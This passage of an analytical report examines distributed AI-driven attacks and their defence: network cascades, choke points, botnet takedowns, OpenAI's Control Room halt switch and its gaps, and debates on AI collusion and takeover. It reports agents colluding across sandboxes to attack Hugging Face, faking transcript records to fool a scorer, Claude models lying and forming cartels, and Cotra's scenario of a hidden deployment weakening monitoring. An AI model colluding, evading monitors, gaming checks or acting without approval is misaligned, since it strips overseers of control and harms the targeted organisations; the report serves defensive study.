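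Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, modelled this process for whole networks. Their example was the September 2003 blackout in Italy, when power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network that controlled other stations, causing more stations to fail.

The model has two networks, such as power and communications, with the same number of nodes. Each node, such as a power station or a communications hub, depends on one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network. When some nodes in one network fail at random, their partners fail too. Those failures cut off more nodes, whose partners then fail, and this continues until no more nodes fail.

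Suppose each node has k links on average, placed at random, and a share s of the nodes in one network survives the initial failure. The share x that still works at the end satisfies:

- For a single network: x = s(1 − e^(−kx))
- For two dependent networks: x = s(1 − e^(−kx))²

The square appears because a node needs a connection to the main group in both networks. With k = 4, a single network keeps a main group until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes, but a dependent pair collapses after 39 percent of the nodes in one network have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from about 31 percent to almost none. A single network shrinks gradually, so its operators would have more warning.

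The model leaves out much of what protects real networks, including batteries, backup generators, repairs, and isolated areas that can run on their own power. Each of these protections loosens the coupling between the networks. For example, a communications hub with eight hours of battery power may keep working until the electricity returns. The model also pairs every node with exactly one partner, which is unrealistic because many facilities can draw on several suppliers and some need none.

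Other omissions make the model too optimistic. In real blackouts, power from a failed line shifts to others and may overload lines that are still connected. Links also tend to join nearby facilities, so one storm can damage neighbouring parts of both networks. The model's initial failures are random, but an attacker who knows which facilities others depend on could start with those.

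## Where an attack can be detected and stopped

Defenders can likewise look for what an attack depends on. Most of the attacks described so far relied on something the attacker did not own, such as an account with an AI company, a stolen key or a rented server. A dependency like this is a *choke point* if someone else can monitor it or shut it off.

| Arrangement | What it depends on | Who can cut it off | What is left afterwards |
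|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, hosted model | An account with the model's provider | The provider | Tools and records that another model can use |
| Single agent, local model | A computer with enough processing power | The computer's owner, if the attacker rented or hijacked it | The model's weights, which can run elsewhere |
| Coordinator with workers | The server that runs the coordinator | The company that rents out the server, or the police | Workers that finish their current tasks |
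| Peers that exchange messages | A shared message channel | The channel's owner | Separate agents that may find another channel |
| Parts with no contact | A flaw in the targets, and machines to run on | The targets' owners and their software suppliers | Every copy that nobody has removed |
| A misled or hijacked assistant | The assistant's own access | The company that uses it, or the service that issued its keys | Data the attacker has already copied |

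One attack can fall under several rows. GTG-1002 had a coordinator and relied on a hosted model, so Anthropic could end the campaign's use of Claude without finding the server that ran the framework.

An attack is easier to stop if it needs several components at once. If it needs four, and defenders have an independent 30 percent chance of cutting off each one in time, they have a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7^4) of cutting off at least one. Spares make an attack harder to stop. If the attacker has three accounts and can work with any one of them, the provider has to close all three, and has only about a 3 percent chance (0.3^3) of doing so in time. Defenders therefore gain most by cutting off components that are hard to replace.

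Attackers can easily replace accounts. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who get anonymous access to premium models and register new accounts automatically. It also described PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that uses one of Google's hosted Gemini models to work out where to tap on the screen. PROMPTSPY's operators can remotely change its servers and the keys it uses to access the model, so blocking one key would not disable it. Google disabled the accounts and servers it linked to the operation, and Android's built-in protection now blocks the known versions.

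Computing power can be harder to get without being noticed. SecurityBrief US, a technology news site, describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter an organisation's cloud systems, turned on AI services there and asked for a higher limit on graphics processors. Such a request needs approval, which gives the cloud company a chance to ask why a customer suddenly needs more. Google said it had disabled accounts and other assets, which disrupted several of the campaigns it reported.

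Shutting down a component that several attackers share can disrupt all of them. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) describes the seizure of internet domains for QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used against US critical infrastructure. The seizures cut off access to both platforms at once.

When the parts of an attack have no contact with each other, the best place to stop it is often the flaw they exploit. Google found a previously unknown flaw that criminals planned to use in a mass attack, told the software's maker, and may have prevented the attack. But system owners can't patch a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

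### Two kinds of botnet

Botnets provide the longest record of attempts to shut down distributed attacks. In a *central* botnet, every infected machine gets its commands from one server or a small group of servers. Defenders who seize those servers can cut off all the machines from the attacker and see which ones try to connect.

In a *peer-to-peer* botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of the addresses of some of the others and passes orders along. The operator signs the orders so that nobody else can issue them. Defenders have no single server to seize, but researchers can join with a machine of their own and collect the addresses. In some botnets they can also add addresses that they control to the lists, until the infected machines mostly contact the defenders.

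Emotet was a centrally controlled botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. In *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes how police took control of its infrastructure, which included several hundred servers. Police redirected the infected machines to their own servers, and in April 2021 an update from the German police removed Emotet from the machines. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines TrickBot already controlled.

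GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. In June 2014, US authorities and their partners cut the infected machines off from their operators. To do this, they had to disrupt both the peer-to-peer network and a backup system that gave the machines new domain names to contact. About five weeks later, criminals released a new version without the peer-to-peer design. The new version stayed much smaller than the original network, which did not recover.

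GameOver Zeus was harder to take down because of its peer-to-peer design, but Emotet, which was centrally controlled, made the stronger return. Emotet could come back because it could be installed on machines that another group had already infected. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a botnet's chances of returning depend more on whether its operators can get new machines than on how the old ones communicated.

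A peer-to-peer design can delay a botnet's takedown for many years. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes the long survival of the Sality botnet to this design. Authorities and security experts took Sality down in 2026. Kapko's report is only three months old, so it is too early to judge whether Sality will return.

Attackers find it harder to return when they lose the machines they have compromised as well as their command system. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, reports that in November 2026 US authorities removed the program Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized related domain names. The authorities blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States. Its operators could register new domains quickly, but they would also have to break into servers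 again.

### What happens when a network loses its hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks*, explain why seizing a few servers can disrupt a large network. They studied networks in which most nodes have few links but a few *hubs* have very many. In a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random hardly changed the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. Removing the same number of the most linked nodes more than tripled that average, and removing about 3 percent in this way broke the network into small pieces.

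Random losses do little damage because they mostly hit nodes with few links. Suppose a coordinator directs 100 workers that have no links to one another. If ten of the 101 agents fail at random, the coordinator has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and if it does, the remaining workers can continue. Removing only the coordinator cuts all 100 workers off from one another. If 101 peers can all message one another directly, removing any ten leaves the other 91 connected.

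The result has limits when defenders apply it to attacks, because Albert and colleagues measured whether nodes could still reach one another, and an attack may not need its parts to stay in contact. Copies of the Slammer worm, for example, had no links to one another. If defenders break up a group of agents, each agent may keep working on its last instructions, although the group can no longer share discoveries or change its plan.

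The networks that Albert and colleagues studied did not repair themselves, whereas Emotet's operators built new servers and OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company erased it. Albert and colleagues also started with a complete map, while defenders usually have to find the hubs.

A map of who communicates with whom may also leave out the most important hub, which for OpenAI's July agents was Artifactory. The agents in a team of peers may all be directly linked and still depend on a single provider's model. Removing any one agent would barely affect the team, but the provider could stop it completely.

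### Hosted and local models

A *hosted* model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider receives all the model's input, including the results from an attacker's tools, and can refuse the next request. A *local* model runs on a computer that the user controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the weights. The developer cannot see what users do with the model, stop them or recall the copies.

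An attacker without a suitable processor may run an open-weight model through an *inference provider*, a company that runs models for others and can monitor the work and stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers, inference providers, companies that offer AI applications, and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule could make hosted open-weight models easier to monitor, but it would have little effect on an attacker who runs a local copy and ignores the law.

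A provider that can see a request may still not recognise it as part of an attack, and this is harder when the work is divided among several agents or providers. Anthropic, which could see only the Claude part of GTG-1002's campaign, called for the industry to share more information about threats. Such sharing would not cover local models, which exploit_agent combined with hosted ones. If the providers of the hosted models had closed its accounts, the local models could have continued the work, though perhaps less well.

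Attacks are also rare among a provider's ordinary traffic. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and its classifier flags 90 percent of the attack sessions and 0.1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 90 attack sessions and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Banning every flagged account would cut off thousands of honest customers a day, but having a person check each case first would give attackers more time.

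Investigating after the event can reduce these errors, because several weak signs together may be convincing. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse of its public models in this way, and can combine information from many accounts. But the attack may be over before investigators reach a conclusion.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its most capable models. The company trains them to behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. If one of these protections fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or alert somebody.

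*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust training alone to prevent harm. Its frontier models train without an internet connection, inside three layers of barriers, and teams of its strongest models keep testing whether they can get out. When staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring.

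OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops research jobs. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
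3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The switch works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, because the refusal comes from the software that runs the model. This is useful when one job contains many agents, since withdrawing their shared permission is far faster than stopping them one by one. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

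If Control Room breaks down, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it, so an agent could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room. But an ordinary fault in Control Room could also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once.

A limit of 35 seconds is short compared with the length of most AI-driven attacks. At their peak rate of several requests a second, GTG-1002's agents could have made perhaps a hundred more requests in that time. The self-copying agents that Air and colleagues tested took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. A worm as fast as Slammer would grow about 17-fold in 35 seconds, but halting a model wouldn't stop it because it doesn't use one.

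The greater limitation is that the switch covers only some models. It could halt a group like the July agents, even without a leader to target, because OpenAI ran all of them. It would not stop attackers who use OpenAI's public services, which run on a separate, more centralised system with its own emergency controls. Neither the switch nor those controls can stop another company's models, an open-weight model on somebody else's computer or a worm that carries its own weights. If a coordinator uses models from several providers, OpenAI could stop only some of its workers.

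Halting a model's output may not stop a program that an agent has already started on another system. The program may keep running until somebody shuts down the machine. For example, stopping the model might not have stopped the July agents' automatic messages.

### Speed and noise

OpenAI recorded its response times in an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A 35-second delay is less than half a percent of that time, so a faster switch would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also decided sooner to stop the job.

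OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits this case because a model in isolated training has no legitimate reason to be online, so the alarm needs little interpretation.

Responses took longer when several organisations were involved or the activity was harder to interpret.

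| Case | Measured response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent, September 2026 | Detection within 15 minutes; OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents first read data from its servers on 11 July; Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, after their activity had already fallen |
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic investigated and banned accounts over ten days |
| Drift tokens, 2025 | The thief began using them on 8 August; Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August |

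The times in the table start at different points and leave out undetected attacks. Even so, only the first response in the table would have been fast enough to interrupt the multi-agent credential theft that SiliconANGLE describes, which took less than six hours.

Detecting a problem early also does not guarantee that an organisation will contain it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began a security response on 5 July 2026, four days before its agents' attack on Hugging Face started.

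Automated attacks can leave defenders plenty of evidence, such as the noisy traces from exploit_agent, but a person or a program has to act on it in time to interrupt the attack. Suppose the invented company's staff read security alerts from nine to five on weekdays, and a six-hour attack begins at six on a Friday evening. The staff see the first alert 57 hours after the attack ends. They can still use the evidence to learn which keys to replace and what the attacker copied, and it may help other organisations that the same attacker has targeted.

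The company could instead let a program respond immediately, as long as the response is easy to undo. If *Payments* receives an unusual request at night, the program can suspend the payment agent's key until somebody checks the request. Suppose a false alarm costs $200 in delayed work and a successful theft costs $100,000. If the suspension always prevents the theft, it is worth the cost when more than 1 alarm in 500 is genuine. An alarm that is right about once in 112 times, like the provider's classifier in the earlier example, would be reliable enough to justify suspending the key, but not a much more expensive response, such as shutting down all five systems for a day.

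## One agent or many services in catastrophic-risk arguments

Early arguments about catastrophic risk from AI were mostly about one very capable agent with its own goal, so stopping or correcting that agent would remove the danger. If the danger comes from many systems with none in charge, stopping any one of them may change little.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case that advanced AI would consist of many systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general ability does not require a single goal-directed agent and that AI development would not naturally produce one.

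### General ability from bounded services

Drexler starts from how people build AI. Researchers choose a task, train a system to do it and release the result as a *service*, which performs the task with limited resources and time. One of his examples is a translation system, which could become far better than any human translator and know a great deal about history and engineering while still only translating.

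A collection of AI services becomes general when one of them develops new services. If no existing service can do a task, the development service trains a new system or combines old ones. Drexler calls such a collection *Comprehensive AI Services*. Together, the services could do whatever tasks an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could, meaning a single AI able to do almost any intellectual task.

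Drexler's model also allows for very fast progress. In older scenarios, an agent rewrites itself to become more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to rewrite itself again. In Drexler's model, research services improve the methods that other research services use, so no agent has to modify itself. Agents are one kind of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

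Drexler also argues that a system made up of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. A buyer and a seller may each pursue a profit, but the two together have no single goal. Similarly, each service could single-mindedly pursue its own task without the collection as a whole having any particular goal.

He does not consider such a world safe. Services could help criminals, support disruptive or addictive products, or help someone build the dangerous agent after all. He also says researchers need to study what conditions might lead a collection of services to start acting like an agent.

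### The case for larger units

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in many skilled jobs before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he doubted that services would stay competitive, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

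Ngo's main reason is that many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his reply, he had to form an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, update it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a capable AI may have separate parts. But if people must specify what each part does, or even understand it, he expects the design to lose to one that learned its own structure.

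The services also need an overseer to combine them, and Ngo thinks it would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Companies would also have a reason to remove people from the process, because a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice only adds delay. A company might therefore end up with an automated system told to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

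The coordinator of an attack is an overseer in this sense, but it does not always need exceptional ability. Incalmo's planner, for example, could be a small model because the researchers had already reduced the job to five broad tasks. Ngo's argument applies better to new kinds of work, for which nobody has prepared a list of tasks.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, based his objection on the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a whole task, from input to output, replaced systems that people had assembled from parts. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Shah's prediction that a single general agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

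Shah expects assembled systems to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, and single systems to take over those tasks as data and computing power grow. Similarly, Kim and colleagues tentatively found that extra agents tended to hurt performance on tasks that a single agent could already do fairly well.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition turns tools into agents. An AI that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one that gives advice and waits for a person to act on it. An agent can also learn better, because it can choose which data to study and which calculations to run. A collection of services could get the same learning advantage from a service that specialises in improving the others, but it could not get the speed and savings while a person had to approve each step. Claude Code's auto mode is an example of this competitive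 pressure towards agents.

Hanson points out that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside them, but disagree about how large each service has to be. Economists ask a similar question about firms. A firm tends to do a job itself if the job needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it usually does better to buy the work from someone else.

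Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but Hanson says most scholars now think even unregulated firms would not grow that large. He suspects that people who expect one unified AI are making a similar mistake. If large AI firms are dangerous, he would first remove rules and costs that favour them, such as the fixed cost of complying with regulation.

Hanson's comparison suggests looking at how easily one AI system can use another. Connector standards such as the Model Context Protocol have made this easier, which favours smaller units. But training a leading model is very expensive, which favours a few large developers. Both effects were visible by 2026.

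### The agent teams of 2026

The agent teams of 2026 combine general models with divided work, so they fit neither picture exactly. Ngo and Shah were closer on how developers would build AI, because most agents in these teams are copies of general models rather than narrow systems trained for a single job. A written instruction is often enough to make one copy look for flaws and another check its findings.

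Drexler came closer to predicting how people would use AI. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked on separate statements, and exploit_agent combined models from several sources.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the idea that bounded tasks lead to bounded behaviour. Each of OpenAI's agents had one narrow task, but this did not limit the methods they would use, and hundreds of them attacked another company because they expected it to help them complete their tasks.

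Drexler could fairly reply that these were general agents that used tools and ran for a long time, not narrow services. But then the safety of his model depends on developers choosing to build narrow services, and the leading developers have mostly built general models.

### Whether separate systems would collude

If no single AI can be trusted, people could have several AI systems check one another. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive their users. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can readily prevent this, and returned to the argument in 2022 and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His argument concerns systems that answer questions, which have fewer ways to act than agents with tools.

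He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table compares them with the July attack.

| Easier | Harder | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | About 1,200 used the main message board |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Most agents in the tests never joined, and the attack went ahead |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and opposed aims | About 95 percent of the attackers ran on one model |
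| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Any agent that found the board could post to it |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One decision each, with little to observe | They worked for days and read one another's results |
| All the systems know these conditions hold | They lack this shared knowledge | The board gave them much of the same information |

The number of agents was the only condition in this case that made collusion harder, so the case does not refute Drexler. It shows how the conditions can change without anyone deciding that they should, because OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes and the agents made their own channel between them.

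His second and third conditions work together. Suppose 20 systems check a design, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting a hidden danger. If one report is enough to stop the project and the reports are independent, the chance that none of the systems reports the danger is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If the systems are so alike that they amount to two independent checkers, the chance is 0.8^2, or 64 percent.

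Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects this approach. He sees no reason to trust an arrangement designed by people to stop 20 much more intelligent systems from cooperating when all of them could gain by it. The systems might find a way to cooperate that the designers had not considered.

Drexler replies that he has to show only that some arrangement would work, while his opponents have to show that every arrangement would fail. This is logically fair, but it doesn't settle whether developers would choose an arrangement that works. Drexler expects them to, because varied critics also improve answers. However, restricting communication makes good decisions harder when each system holds a different part of the information needed, as in Anthropic's group voting tests.

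### Three routes to catastrophe

Arguments about catastrophe make different assumptions about how AI systems are organised.

| Route | What has to act as one | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant agent | Decisions at the highest level | One system gets far enough ahead that no rival can stop it |
| Many copies acting together | The copies' actions | Copies run in many places and share a goal, or react alike |
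| Interactions that nobody intends | Nothing | Many systems affect one another, and people respond too slowly |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government or an AI could be a singleton. An AI could run as millions of copies and use many separate tools and still be a singleton, as long as no rival could overrule it.

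An AI could become a singleton by improving so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Hanson thinks such a sudden lead is unlikely because single innovations are rarely large enough to produce one. If the AI improved more slowly, it would have to stay ahead of its rivals, defeat them or absorb them, and people would have more time to respond.

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared the aim of defeating humanity, their numbers alone would make them dangerous.

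The argument depends heavily on that shared aim. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes a version in which people have already given AIs different roles, and the AIs use those roles together to take control. It presents this as one possible story and separately lists the dangerous capabilities it would require.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, gave a more detailed scenario in August 2026. Agents would first set up a hidden deployment, a group of copies running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They would then draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gain control over the development of later models. Governments and armed forces might depend on those models by then.

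Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She felt the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. One reason was that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents faked the records to fool an automated scorer, but they could also mislead a person reading the transcripts.

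"More than half of the way" is a judgement, since nobody has a way to measure it. The agents did not hide their activity very carefully, and they were trying to score well on their tests. The step to a lasting, hidden group with a larger aim may be harder than Cotra expects, or developers may block it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives three reasons to expect groups of agents to become more ambitious, loosely following a 2026 argument by Hu and Mallen. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, which gives them more reason to recruit others. If agents in a group acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals may spread further because the agents that hold them seek more influence. And when developers shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden groups are the most likely to survive. The foundation calls the evidence from July mixed because the agents kept to an unambitious goal.

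In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, computer scientist Cal Newport questions how much anyone can learn from the agents' written reasoning. He cites research showing that models sometimes invent plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer. This makes it harder to establish what the July agents were trying to do, but it does not cast doubt on the messages they sent or the data they read from Hugging Face.

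**Interactions that nobody intends.** *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** Agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as when the agents in Anthropic's game-building teams made changes that clashed.
- **Conflict:** Agents with different goals harm one another or waste resources, as when copies of one model sabotaged each other's translations of a program.
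- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, emergent agency, and security weaknesses that arise between agents. Emergent agency means a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.

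Unstable feedback can arise without bad intentions. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents monitor each other's orders for a scarce part, and each orders 20 percent more than the other just did. After 13 steps, the orders are more than ten times their original size, which takes 13 minutes if the agents respond once a minute. If each ordered 20 percent less than the other, the orders would shrink instead. Both agents could pass any test of how well they kept their own company supplied.

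*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) covers threats that arise between agents, and warns that an attacker can avoid oversight by spreading the work among many of them.

Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) treats something like Drexler's collection of services as a possible danger. General ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this a "patchwork AGI". A developer that tests each agent separately for dangerous abilities could miss those that appear only when the agents work together.

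The paper proposes controlled markets in which agents trade under rules, with audits and reputation records. Such a market could limit accidents among the agents inside it, but it would not stop an attacker who kept their agents outside.

### Why tests of one agent do not settle the safety of a group

An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that an agent that is corrigible on its own may not be corrigible in a group, so developers cannot always rely on tests of a single agent.

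They build on a simpler game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can take an action, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth u to the person, where u may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure of u, but the person knows it. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will allow a helpful action and prevent a harmful one.

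If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a confident agent may do better by not asking. Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how randomly the person decides. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when:

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is unsure of the value and the person is reliable. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it.

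In their two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and one manager oversees both. Running both campaigns splits a fixed budget, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off.

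The table shows what agent 1 expects from each choice.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Agent 1 prefers to wait only if agent 2 scraps its campaign. If agent 2 does not scrap it, the manager might run that campaign alone, which agent 1 expects would lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching. The only stable outcome is for both to launch without asking, because neither agent would then change its choice by itself.

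This follows from the formula. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch changes the total value by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16, well below 0.384, because agent 2's launch reduces agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, because each agent then faces the same choice whatever the others do. But a small departure from this sum can change the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, and two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, and it would act without asking.

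The two-agent analysis makes strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and have one overseer, who knows the true values. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows what the other believes. In the advertising example, each agent knows that the other disagrees with it about both campaigns, but neither reconsiders its own beliefs. Agents that could communicate might agree to wait or might mislead one another.

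The result also requires that the agents be able to act without approval. An outside control such as OpenAI's Control Room can remove that ability, so the result matters most when safety depends on agents choosing to wait for approval.

An earlier version of the paper applies the idea to cyber defence. Two countries' AI systems detect the same threat, and each would wait for approval if the other were switched off. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Waiting has the higher expected payoff only if the estimated chance that the other system will wait is above one in three. Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so this threshold is not an estimate for real systems.

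Monitoring, like corrigibility, can fail when it is applied to each agent separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that this happens when an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents. In August 2026 the foundation found very few tests of groups of agents in the reports that developers publish with new models. One was Vending Bench Arena, in which AI-run businesses compete.

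In that test, training that can improve one agent caused problems in a group. Claude models lied to competitors and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8 when Anthropic left that training out. But an agent that does not resist hostile agents is easier to exploit. A group test also covers only the groups that the testers try, so it cannot prove that every larger or differently connected group would be safe.

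### Seizing, disrupting and running systems

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that AI could take control of the world's important systems. Power stations, banks, hospitals and armies use different equipment, answer to different institutions, and keep some controls off the internet. Access is also uneven among connected systems. Even on an undefended test network, Guan and colleagues' worm failed to take control of almost a third of the machines on average.

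Breaking into a system is also different from making it do useful work. An attacker *seizes* a system by gaining the power to give it commands, *disrupts* it by stopping it from working, and *runs* it by keeping it working for the attacker's purposes. In the invented company, stolen keys could be enough to seize *Payments*. Running it would also require banks to accept the transfers, suppliers to keep delivering, and staff not to notice or not to object. An attacker who seized *Building controls* would still need somebody to replace any fan that broke.

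Suppose an attacker wants to run 20 sites for a month, and each has a 1 percent chance per day of a fault that someone must fix in person. The attacker should expect about six such faults, and the chance of having none is about 0.2 percent. An AI without robots or willing people at the sites would lose the sites one by one, even if nobody fought back.

An attacker may not need to break into every system, or to run any of them. If an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of breaking into each of 20 systems, the chance of getting into all 20 is about 1 in 29 billion, but the chance of getting into at least three is about 96 percent. If a tenth of that 30 percent chance comes from a flaw that all the systems share, the chance of getting into all 20 rises to about 3 percent.

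A few systems can be enough to cause serious disruption, especially if others depend on them. CrowdStrike's faulty update accidentally caused such disruption, but its customers recovered almost completely within ten days. Disruption would become a catastrophe only if it outlasted people's reserves and their attempts at repair, or caused harm that they could not reverse in time.

The distinction affects the three routes differently. A hostile singleton would need to keep important systems running for as long as it depended on them, although it could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the work. An attacker who only wants to cause destruction does not need anyone to keep those systems running. Unintended interactions can cause harm without anyone seizing or running anything.

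Cotra's scenario is the hardest for the sceptic to answer because the AI does not have to break into most of the systems it ends up controlling. Companies and governments would connect the systems, give the AI access, and keep supplying electricity, staff and repairs. The AI's hacking ability would then matter less than how much of the systems' operation people had handed over and how quickly they could take it back.
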